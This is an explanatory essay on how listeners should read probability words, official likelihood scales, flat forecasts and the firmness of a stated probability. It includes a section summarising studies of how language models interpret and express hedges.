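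The severity of an event also affects how people interpret these words. In another experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A natural explanation is that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news, and speakers often do. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report a study of how people would tell a friend that the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to choose phrases such as "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform tended to choose "evenly probable". Listeners don't always correct enough for this softening, and in some exchanges they judged the more serious event to be the less probable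 one.

Hedges can also influence a decision separately from the probability they convey. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" draws attention to success, while "it is quite uncertain that the treatment will help" draws attention to failure. Dhami and Mandel report that people were more willing to recommend a treatment described in the positive way, even though they took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability. The psychologist Teigen calls such implications "surplus" meanings and finds them in numbers as well as words. A listener who converts the hedge to a number before deciding is less likely to be swayed by the wording.

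### Official vocabularies

One remedy is to publish definitions, as Kent wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "unlikely" as below 33%. David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers take the words that way, and *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, summarises the results. In one study, participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports. Their interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time when they could click through to a table of definitions, and 40% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. Participants who had the table opened it for only about one item in eight. In another study, participants on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%.

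The IPCC's scheme is partly to blame. Its "likely" includes everything that is also "very likely", but an ordinary reader would assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. Readers' political views and beliefs about climate change also affected their answers.

American intelligence agencies use separate bands. The directive known as *ICD 203* gives analysts two sets of seven terms to choose from, one built around "likely" and the other around "probable". In the first set, "almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The directive dates in its present form from 2015, and later amendments, printed in ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, require annual training for analysts. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

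Wintle and colleagues tested these terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. The researchers divided the overlap between each person's range and the official band by the total span the two covered. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

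With the words alone, the average overlap was 32%. A link to the table raised it to only 39%, and a pop-up shown when the reader pointed at the word raised it to 40%. Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it. Printing the band in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%. Kent's poets were largely right about readers, who mostly ignore a glossary unless it is in front of them.

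A fixed vocabulary helps the writers more. Under the present standard, two members of Kent's board could not both have signed "likely" if one meant 20% and the other 80%. The words can also be checked against outcomes, because between 55% and 80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. *ICD 203* also requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty. The National Intelligence University traces the related duty, to state a level of confidence and explain its basis, to reforms that followed the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

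But the bands are still wide. "Likely" covers both 55% (odds of about 1.2 to 1) and 80% (4 to 1). None of the seven terms distinguishes a 1-in-200 risk from a 1-in-20,000 risk. The vocabularies also differ from one another, as the table shows. Kent's ranges come from the synonyms listed in the essay.

| Word | Kent | *ICD 203* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | above 90% |
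| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | above 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | below 33% |

An American analyst who thinks an event is 60% probable should call it "likely", while an IPCC author should not. People continue to propose new scales, including one in a Cipher Brief opinion piece that defines "possible" as 30–50%, although Kent wanted the word to carry no odds. A listener who recognises an official vocabulary should check that the speaker is following it before applying its definitions, because a retired analyst talking over dinner, for example, may not be.

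### Percentages also need reading

A percentage removes most, but not all, of this ambiguity. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer "50%" mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of "I have no idea", rather than as a probability.

Averaging people's estimates can mislead when some of them say 50% because they have no idea. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a rare event. Seventy think it is 10%, and the other thirty have no idea and say 50%. The average is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, more than double the estimate of the seventy who had an opinion.

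A second question can often separate the two meanings. If a commenter gives a 50% chance that office employment will fall by at least a tenth, the listener can ask about a fall of at least a fifth. Answering "fifty-fifty" again implies no chance of a fall between a tenth and a fifth, which hardly anyone believes. Someone who really believed the first 50% would give the larger fall a lower probability.

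Other numbers are approximate because they are rounded. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round, so "70%" usually means "about 70%", while "52%" suggests that the speaker worked out a specific figure. A listener shouldn't take "70%" to rule out 68%.

The grammar around a number can also change its effect. Dhami and Mandel explain that "I am 70% sure" usually presents the uncertainty as the speaker's own, while "there is a 70% chance" presents it as a feature of the world. According to Ulmer and colleagues, experiments by Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen found that the impersonal form seems more trustworthy and the personal form more agreeable and engaging. If the commenter switched from "I'm 80% sure" to "there's an 80% chance", some readers would trust the forecast more, even though the commenter had learned nothing new.

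If both sentences express a credence, they commit the speaker to the same thing. The fair price of a bet that pays $1 is 70 cents under either wording, and the Brier score will be the same. The impersonal form is at most a hint that the number came from another source, such as a weather service or a published model. A listener who cares about the difference can ask whose number it is.

### Hedges from language models

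People now also read hedges written by large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They asked each model each question ten times and compared the answers with the human benchmark. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The models also gave somewhat higher values than people for "likely", "probable", "unlikely" and "improbable". The gap seemed larger for "unlikely" and "improbable", though the evidence for that difference was weak.

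So if a medical chatbot calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may assume a lower risk than the model itself associates with the word. But the test used isolated words and a single set of instructions, and models interpret hedging words less consistently in context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models read a speaker's hedge as expressing more certainty when they judged the statement to be true. People showed the same effect, but it was much smaller. This is a reason to be cautious when asking a chatbot what someone else meant by "probably".

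The same researchers also tested the models' consistency by giving each one a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. The small open model Llama 3 8B was off by almost 28 points, worse than the 25 it would have scored by answering 50 every time. Another small model, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes rated even "impossible" at "50%, given no additional context" when asked to explain its answer, much like a person who says "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

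A model can interpret hedges well but still use them badly in its own answers. Duan and colleagues collected GPT-4o's hedged answers to science questions and calculated the value for each hedge that best predicted whether the answers were correct. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, whereas people would read it as 0.85. The value for "almost certain" was 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 for "I think", so the stronger phrase was no better a sign of a right answer. The value for "likely" was zero, which is hard to believe and suggests some of the estimates are unreliable.

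On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers measured how well the hedges separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.41 when they interpreted the hedges as people do, and about 0.6 when they used values fitted to the models' own answers. GPT-4o's wording therefore carried some information about its accuracy, but it would have misled a reader who took the hedges in their ordinary sense.

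The setting of a conversation also affects how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when playing a citizen before a monarch, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one of the two or neither. The link between confident wording and correct answers ranged from perfect to reversed, depending on the model and the role.

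Training can make a model's hedges match its confidence more closely. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked three open models each question repeatedly. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its answers that did not contradict that one. They then scored how well the model's hedges matched its confidence, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relation. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and at most 0.59 when asked to hedge. The researchers then trained the models on their own answers with suitable hedges added, using the averages from Vogel and colleagues as a guide. For example, an answer with a confidence between 55% and 70% got a "likely". The best score rose to 0.79, and in the one model they checked, the share of correct answers fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

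This shows that a model can learn to report how consistent its answers are, which is different from how accurate they are. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will label it "certain" and receive a perfect score. Newer models have surpassed those used in the accuracy and training studies, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Still, without a record of a model's answers to similar questions, a reader has no good reason to treat its "very likely" as an 85% chance of being right.

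### From a word to a decision

A listener can usually deal with a hedge in three steps. Suppose a careers adviser tells the student from the earlier example that a collapse in entry-level accounting jobs is "likely".

The student first turns "likely" into a range. Different people take the word to mean anything from about 50% to 95%, so that range is a safe starting point if the adviser isn't following an official vocabulary.

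The student then uses context to narrow the range. The best clue is how the adviser has used the word before. Perhaps the adviser once called a job offer "likely" and, when pressed, said that meant 70%. The adviser's motives also matter, since someone who dislikes giving bad news may have chosen a milder word than the evidence supported. The student settles on 60–85%. If the advice had come from a chatbot, its record on similar questions would have been a better guide than its tone.

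Finally, the student checks whether the range includes the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a second qualification costs $3,000 and would save the student $10,000 in lost earnings if the jobs disappeared. It is worth buying if the probability that the jobs will disappear is above 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 30%. The whole range is above 30%, so the student can buy the qualification without asking what "likely" meant.

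If the qualification costs $7,000, the threshold is 70%, which falls inside the range. Buying it would lose the student $1,000 on average at 60% and gain $1,500 at 85%, so the student should now ask the adviser for a number. Dhami and Mandel report that most people prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers, so many advisers won't offer a number unprompted. If the adviser had said "possible", the student would have needed to ask even about the cheaper qualification, since that word can mean anything from barely above zero to about 50%.

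## Whether a flat statement expresses a probability

Many forecasts are flat statements, with no number or hedge to show how sure the speaker is. The commenter could have written only, "AI will wipe out a lot of office jobs in the next few years," and the careers adviser could have told the student, "Entry-level accounting jobs will collapse." A listener has to decide whether such a statement expresses a probability at all and, if it does, roughly which one.

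### Four readings of "will"

Suppose John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam, who knows John's tastes, thinks it 55% likely that he will choose Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) gives this example. Philosophers disagree about what such an answer conveys.

| Reading | What "He'll bring Indian" conveys | Does it fit Liam's 55%? |
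|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Liam is certain of it | No |
| Knowledge | Liam knows it | No |
| High credence | Liam's credence is above a threshold, such as 90% | Only if the threshold is below 55% |
| Best guess | Indian is Liam's pick among the possible answers | Yes |

Reading a flat statement as a claim to knowledge doesn't give it a fixed probability, because a person can be very sure of something, and even right about it, without knowing it. The usual example is someone who gets the correct time from a stopped clock by luck.

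### Belief and the guest list

One way to get from a flat statement to a number is to assume that people state what they believe, and that believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold. Keefe (2024) points out in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* that it's hard to explain why the threshold should be 0.75 and not 0.749, and that it seems to move with the stakes. A person may believe that the bank is open on Saturday until a friend's life depends on it, and then withhold belief without having learned anything new about the bank.

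A deeper problem is that a person with a probability threshold for belief can believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. Suppose 98 people have accepted an invitation and each is 99% likely to come, independently of the others. A host with a 90% threshold believes of each guest that they will come. But the chance that all 98 will come is 0.99 to the power of 98, or about 37%, so the host does not believe that everyone will come. Even with eleven guests, the chance that all of them will come is below 90%. With 300 guests, the host would be 95% sure that someone would be missing, and would believe this while also believing of each guest that they would come. The philosopher Weatherson thinks no rational person could knowingly be even in the milder position of believing two claims separately but not together.

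Lotteries create the same problem at much higher thresholds. In a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, each ticket is 99.95% likely to lose. A person with a 99% threshold therefore believes that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery will produce the same conflict.

A threshold of 100% avoids both problems, since someone who is certain of each guest can be certain of them all. Some philosophers therefore identify belief with certainty. One of them, Dylan Dodd, argues that a belief leaves no room for its opposite, just as a map that shows Amsterdam east of Paris leaves no room for Amsterdam to lie to the west. Keefe answers that people also draw maps to explore hypotheses they doubt, so a map can exclude a possibility that its owner has not ruled out. Similarly, "He'll bring Indian" is incompatible with Chinese food,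 which Liam has not ruled out.

The certainty view also implies that people believe hardly anything, since they are almost never completely sure. Roger Clarke, another defender, replies that credences depend on context, so a person can count as certain when no doubt is relevant to the conversation. Keefe rejects this and concludes that "belief" is vague, with borderline cases and no exact threshold.

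Even without an exact threshold for making a flat statement, several statements that are each likely to be true may be unlikely to all be true. If a consultant's report contains ten flat predictions, each 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all ten will come true is only about 35%.

### The case for weak belief and weak assertion

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that believing something requires only thinking it likely, a much weaker requirement than most philosophers had set. Part of their evidence is that it sounds odd to say, "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win." The sentence no longer sounds odd if "know" replaces "think".

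Mandelkern and Dorst argue that an even lower probability can be enough. Suppose Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. If someone asks who will win, "I think Claire will win" is a natural answer, although she has only a 25% chance. Clarke disputes that ordinary belief is so weak in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, arguing that other everyday expressions for belief fail the linguistic tests that Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre rely on.

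Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre did not extend their view to flat statements, which they thought required near-complete confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree. People say which horse will win this afternoon's race even though everyone knows they can't be certain. The usual way to get such a statement is to ask, "What do you think will happen?" Someone who asked "What are you certain of about the election?" would learn little more than that the election will take place. If Liam tells Mark over the phone that John will bring Indian food, Mark can tell the others that Liam thinks so, but not, on that evidence alone, that Liam is sure of it.

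Liam's answer doesn't seem to be short for "I think he'll bring Indian." If it were, "He'll bring Indian, but I don't know" should sound as natural as "I think he'll bring Indian, but I don't know", and it doesn't. Some people say predictions and guesses are different acts from assertion, with looser rules. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to the labels, but they ask for a way to tell these acts apart that doesn't already assume assertion has strict rules.

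On one account, a flat statement gives the speaker's best guess at the question under discussion. A good guess balances the chance of being right against how informative it is. "John will bring something" is almost sure to be true but useless. "He'll bring Indian" may be a better guess, even with a 45% chance of being wrong, because it is more informative.

The credence behind a flat statement then depends on the question it answers. Claire is the best guess at who will win the lottery, even though she has only a 25% chance. But if the question is whether Claire will win, the better answer is no, which has a 75% chance of being right. The same colleague could therefore say "Claire will win" to one person and "No, she won't" to another without any change in credences.

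This can happen with the jobs claim too. Of Anna's four outcomes for office employment, the most likely was a fall of less than a tenth, at 35%, so that is her best guess when asked which of the four will happen. But she also puts 60% on a fall of at least a tenth, so if someone asks whether that will happen, her best guess is yes. Her two flat answers contradict each other, although nothing is wrong with her credences.

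If a speaker picks the most probable of *k* alternatives, that alternative must have a probability of at least 1/*k*. This minimum is 50% for a yes-or-no question, 25% for four kinds of food, and only about 8% for the thirteen candidates in New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor. Mandelkern and Dorst see nothing wrong with saying "Eric Adams will win" about that primary.

The guest list example only just fits this account. Mandelkern and Dorst think a host can answer "Ninety-eight" when asked how many people are coming. The probability of 98 guests is 37.3%, slightly higher than the 37.0% for 97. But if each guest had a 2% chance of staying away, 97 would be about twice as likely as 98, and many hosts would surely still say "Ninety-eight" because 98 people accepted. So some flat answers give a convenient figure that isn't the speaker's best guess.

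### The case for a knowledge norm

A stricter view is that people should make a flat statement only if they know it is true. Timothy Williamson proposed this rule, the knowledge norm, in 1996 and started the current debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the case for the rule rests largely on how some sentences and replies sound.

One such sentence is "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining." Both halves could be true, yet it sounds absurd. Under the knowledge norm, the speaker would have to know both halves, which is impossible. If the speaker knows the second half, it must be true, since nobody can know a falsehood. The speaker then doesn't know that it is raining, which is the first half.

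Mandelkern and Dorst reply with an example from a game show. A contestant is asked when the Seven Years' War began and admits to not knowing. The host insists on a guess, and the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." The date is wrong, but the answer is a proper one to give. The contestant can't properly say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If a lack of knowledge made this sentence improper, the guess alone would be just as improper.

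It also sounds odd to say "John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will", or "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost." To explain these sentences in the same way, the norm would have to demand absolute certainty, which a grocery clerk could rarely meet when telling a customer where to find the squash. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* defends a certainty norm whose standard for certainty varies with context. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that the standard shifts easily enough. If Catherine says she is sure that John will bring Indian, and a friend asks whether she is certain, she can't answer "No, of course I'm not certain" without seeming to take back what she said.

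Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively propose instead a norm of pretence, which requires speakers to act as if they are absolutely certain of a flat statement while making it. The pretence ends with the statement, so the contestant can say that the war started in 1760 and then add, in a new sentence, that this is only a guess. Orders seem to work similarly, since "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd too. But they call their norm "deeply puzzling" and say they don't know why it would exist.

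Another argument for the knowledge norm is that people often reply to a flat statement by asking "How do you know?", taking for granted that the speaker knows. But the question isn't always natural. Suppose Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring, and offers "He'll get Indian" only when Mark presses him. It would be silly to then ask Liam how he knows.

"How do you know?" may also be a request for reasons. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, points out that nobody asks it again after accepting that a speaker's reasons are excellent. If the fact that people ask it showed that flat statements require knowledge, the fact that they ask "How can you be certain?" would show that flat statements require certainty.

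Mandelkern and Dorst point out that "Are you sure?" and "Do you know that?" are ordinary replies to "John will bring Indian", but "Do you think that?" is strange. They conclude that a flat statement commits the speaker to believing it but leaves open how sure the speaker is. However, "How do you know?" is a much more natural reply to "John will bring Indian" than to "I think John will bring Indian." Their explanation is that "I think" suggests a lack of knowledge, whereas the flat statement suggests nothing either way. A defender of the knowledge norm can answer that listeners ask "How do you know?" because they take the flat statement as a claim to know.

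Lotteries provide a third argument. After a draw, it seems wrong for a speaker who knows only the odds to tell a friend, "Your ticket did not win," however large the lottery. This suggests that no probability below 100% is enough to justify a flat statement. Yet when Miriam says she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement, Lucy can reasonably reply, "You're not going to win the lottery!" One likely reason for the difference is that, after the draw, the friend will assume the speaker has seen the result. Graham notes that even Matthew Benton, who defends the knowledge norm, gives such cases little weight because people's judgements about them vary.

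Graham also notes that people who make flat statements may present themselves as knowing, even if no rule forbids them to speak without knowledge. For a listener interpreting a forecast, how speakers present themselves matters more than any such rule, which would mainly determine whether they deserve blame for being wrong.

Experiments on the rule have given conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, participants read about Maria, a collector whose very accurate inventory lists a certain Rolex. Over 80% of participants said Maria should not tell a guest she owned the watch when the inventory was wrong about it, compared with only 3% when the inventory was right. This seems to show that people think flat statements must at least be true.

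But "should" can refer to what serves Maria's aims or to what a rule permits. Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the study, and 180 of 202 participants said Maria should not make the claim. Half of those 180 had to choose between two explanations, and 64% of them said she would break no rule but would fail in her intention to tell the truth. When the researchers reworded the test to ask clearly about rules, most participants accepted false statements that the speaker had good reason to believe.

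*Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, which defends the knowledge norm, counters that follow-up studies found a flaw in one set of opposing experiments and restored the original result. Even Turri's opponents have not found support for a very weak standard of assertion. In one of their experiments, participants judged that a hunch was not a good enough basis for a flat statement. Mandelkern and Dorst can reply that the standard varies with the setting, but then a listener needs to know the setting before inferring a probability from the statement.

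### What readers take from "will"

These arguments are mostly about what speakers may properly say. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked readers what such words convey. In the survey, which the CIA released in 1994, 240 intelligence analysts chose a probability for each expression, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%, and 63 policy officers answered a shorter version.

| Expression | Commonest answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within ten points of it (analysts / policy officers) |
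|---|---|---|
| Are | 100% / 100% | 96% / 92% |
| Will | 100% / 100% | 91% / 91% |
| Undoubtedly | 100% / 90% | 81% / 86% |
| Almost certainly | 90% / 90% | 99% / 94% |
| Believe | 70% / 70% | 55% / 54% |

More than nine in ten respondents in each group therefore took "will" to mean at least 90%. Analysts agreed more about "will" than about "undoubtedly", so a forecaster who adds "undoubtedly" for emphasis may gain nothing. Analysts agreed much less about "believe", which Kent had listed as a synonym for "probable". The surrounding words helped a little. When analysts saw "we believe" in a sentence about what "will not be", their most common answer rose to 80%, and 76% of them were within ten points of it.

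Wark admits that the survey was administered informally and that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within offices could have affected the answers. The respondents were also professionals who saw "will" in a list of expressions about likelihood, which is very different from hearing it at dinner. Mark's willingness to report only what Liam "thinks" suggests that people make more allowance in casual conversation. It remains uncertain how readers of a news comment take "will".

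Still, a listener could infer a much higher probability than the speaker has in mind. On Mandelkern and Dorst's account, Liam could say either "John will bring Indian" or "I think John will bring Indian" with the same 55% credence. If listeners interpreted these statements as Wark's respondents did, they would take the first to mean about 100% and the second about 70%. If John brought Indian to 55% of many such dinners, Liam's 55% forecasts would have an average Brier score of about 0.25, while a listener who treated each flat answer as 100% would average 0.45.

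The gap can also cost the student money. Suppose a $7,000 qualification would save the student $10,000 in a collapse. If the student takes the adviser's "will" to mean 95%, buying the qualification seems to gain $2,500 on average. If the adviser is only 55% sure, and that credence is reasonable, buying it loses $1,500 on average.

### The rewards of sounding confident

Speakers may have reasons to make a flat statement even when they know that listeners will read too much certainty into it. Readers who take "will" as near-certainty may give the jobs claim more attention than they would if it came with "80%". The risk is that the claim turns out to be false, which would refute a forecast of 100% but not one of 80%.

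That danger grows with the number of claims a listener checks. Suppose a calibrated commenter makes ten independent claims, is 80% sure of each and states them all flatly. A listener who checks only one claim has a 20% chance of finding it false. A listener who checks all ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one false.

Probably no one will check the jobs claim even once. Nobody can settle it for years, few readers will remember who made it, and its vague wording leaves room for excuses. So dropping the "80%" could attract immediate attention at little risk.

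However, speakers may be able to sound confident without hiding their uncertainty. Impersonal wording tends to seem more trustworthy, so an adviser who firmly says "There's a 70% chance" may lose little trust by including the number.

### How to interpret a flat statement

The student can learn a lot about what the adviser meant by "Entry-level accounting jobs will collapse" from the conversation around it, starting with the question the adviser was answering. If the student asked, "Will these jobs collapse?", the adviser had only two answers to choose from, and a flat yes suggests a credence above 50%. If the student asked, "What do you think will happen to accounting?", the adviser may have chosen from five or six possible futures, and a collapse could be the best guess at 30%.

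The adviser may have been repeating a professional body's forecast that he or she doesn't believe, rather than guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a teacher privately believes in creationism but tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. The student should therefore ask whose view the adviser was giving.

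The student should also consider what the adviser thought was at stake. A cook who is fairly sure a curry has no cheese in it might say flatly that it has none to a friend who mildly dislikes cheese, but should not say so to a friend with a deadly allergy. The adviser's flat statement is better evidence of a high credence if the adviser knew the student was about to spend $7,000 than if the two were chatting over coffee. It is weaker evidence if the adviser earns a commission on the course.

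Finally, the student can ask, "Are you sure?" An answer such as "Yes, the three biggest firms have cancelled their graduate schemes" gives evidence as well as expressing confidence. A "no" doesn't necessarily withdraw the statement. People can stand by what they said about where their car is while admitting that they aren't absolutely certain, since someone might have stolen it. The student therefore needs to find out how likely the adviser thinks the statement is. If the adviser says, "No, but I'd put it at 60%," and the student trusts that number, the $3,000 qualification is still worth buying and the $7,000 one is not.

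## Judging how firm a number is

The adviser now says there is a 60% chance that entry-level accounting jobs will collapse. That number could come from months of research or a moment's thought, and the student can't tell which from the number alone. The difference matters because a casual guess might change a lot by next week. Philosophers call a credence resilient if more evidence or thought would hardly change it.

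### Two people at 50%

Nadia and Tom both say the adviser's next forecast has a 50% chance of coming true. Nadia has never seen the adviser make a forecast, while Tom has kept a tally of 198, of which 99 came true. The next three forecasts then all come true. Nadia should raise her estimate a lot, and Tom should barely change his.

A Beta distribution shows how far the person's probability moves with each new result. It is a curve over all the rates at which the adviser's forecasts might come true, from 0% to 100%, and is highest over the rates the person finds most likely. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. The person's probability that the next forecast will come true is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*.

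Nadia starts at Beta(1,1), a flat distribution in which every rate is equally likely. Tom started there too, but his tally has since moved him to Beta(100,100), a narrow peak around 50%. Three successes move Nadia to Beta(4,1), which gives a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The same three successes move Tom to Beta(103,100), which gives 103 ÷ 203, or 50.7%.

Before the three results came in, Nadia and Tom would each have paid 50 cents for a $1 bet on the next forecast, but they would have valued a bet on all three differently. Nadia's probability for three successes in a row was 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 25%, because each success would have raised her opinion of the adviser. Tom's was 12.7%, close to the 12.5% chance of getting three heads in a row with a fair coin.

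Nadia knew her credence would change, but not in which direction. One success would have raised it to 67%, and one failure would have lowered it to 33%. She thought these equally likely, so her expected credence was still 50%. Anyone who expects new evidence to raise their credence on average should already have a higher credence.

### From weight to resilience

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount, which he called its weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum. Relevant new evidence can therefore lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white balls with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a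 white ball is one half in both cases, but the weight is greater in the first.

Keynes denied that a conclusion with more weight is "more likely to be right". In his theory, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, so 50% can be exactly right even when the evidence is thin. He also doubted that weight mattered much in practice. He found it plausible that people should consider it before acting, but he could hardly think of a clear example, and he found no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence.

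A student who accepts the adviser's 60% would decline the $7,000 qualification, which is worth buying only above 70%. Suppose a day's research would move the student's estimate to either 40% or 80%, with equal chances. At 80%, the student buys the qualification and gains $1,000 on average. At 40%, the student doesn't buy it and loses nothing. So the research is worth half of $1,000, or $500. If it could move the estimate only to 58% or 62%, it would be worth nothing, because the student would decline the qualification either way. The reference entry *Credal resilience* notes that new information is usually worth more to people whose credences are less resilient.

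The term "resilience" comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*. Another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz, explains it as "invariance under conditionalisation", which means that a person's credence stays the same when they learn something new. Whether it stays the same depends on what they learn. In Schwarz's example, someone who understands how a coin toss works will stick to 50% for heads after hearing about the weather, but would become certain of the result if they knew exactly how the coin left the thumb.

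Weight and resilience usually grow together, as they did for Tom. Donskov (2026), in *Doxastic resilience*, notes that evidence that agrees with a person's current credence should leave the number unchanged and make it harder to move. But additional evidence can also make a credence less resilient. If Tom learns that the adviser switched to an untested method yesterday, his 50% becomes almost as easy to move as Nadia's. A credence can also be firm for bad reasons, such as stubbornness, so a listener may still want to ask what evidence it is based on.

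### "12%, but I'd expect to move"

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis argues against the common practice of rounding a number to show uncertainty about it. In his example, a speaker thinks there is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. If that number is only a guess, the speaker is tempted to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead, because "12%" may look like false precision, which means giving a figure more exactly than its basis justifies. A doctor who has seen one patient in seven recover would be falsely precise if she reported a recovery rate of 14.285%.

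Lewis objects that rounding 12% to 10% lowers it by a sixth, and that the error carries over into anything calculated from the rounded number. If a charity could save 60,000 lives in a famine, its expected benefit is 7,200 lives at 12% and 6,000 at 10%. The listener also learns very little from the rounding about how unsure the speaker is. Some people who say "10%" mean exactly that, and someone who says "roughly 10%" may or may not mean to rule out 30%.

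Lewis would keep the 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move it by 6 percentage points. The speaker can later do the five hours of work and check that prediction. The speaker could also compare the number with a better forecaster's, for example by saying "12%, but I'm 95% sure that the typical superforecaster would say something between 0% and 45%".

Even with the added remark, a listener doesn't know which new estimates the speaker thinks are possible, or how likely each one is. The speaker might expect to end up at 6% or 18% with equal chances, or might see a 75% chance of falling to 8% and a 25% chance of rising to 24%. In both cases the average estimate is 12% and the average movement is 6 points. But a charity that will act only if the risk is above 20% has a reason to pay for the five hours only in the second case.

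One commenter on the post worried that a man in the pub, told that the chance of famine was 12.4%, would assume he was talking to an expert. He might then trust the figure more than a rounder one from somebody who actually knew the country. Another commenter expected people to anchor on the 12%, staying too close to the first number they heard, even if the speaker added the remark about five hours. That commenter suggested rounding both numbers, but admitted to having no evidence about the size of the effect.

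Lewis replied that people who anchor on any number they hear might as well anchor on the speaker's best estimate, and that "roughly 12%" might sound less like expertise. He conceded that some listeners will take 12% to be accurate to the nearest point whatever caveats the speaker adds. For them, "roughly 10%" may convey the speaker's view more accurately.

A third commenter asked whether the extra words would be too clumsy for a public document on climate change. Lewis said it depended on the context, but he still generally favoured them. He thought an extra hour of thought shouldn't change a major published estimate much, so its writers would do better to say how far an expert panel might differ from them. He saw no point in adding the extra words for small matters, such as when someone going to the shops says they'll be "back in quarter of an hour-ish".

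### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded. The study used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

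The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands and moved each forecast to the middle of its band. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above two-thirds became 83.3%. They chose the bands to match how analysts usually express uncertainty. Seven bands correspond to the official terms from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we believe". They then calculated how much this rounding worsened the Brier scores.

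| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase with the seven official terms | Increase with three bands | Increase with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

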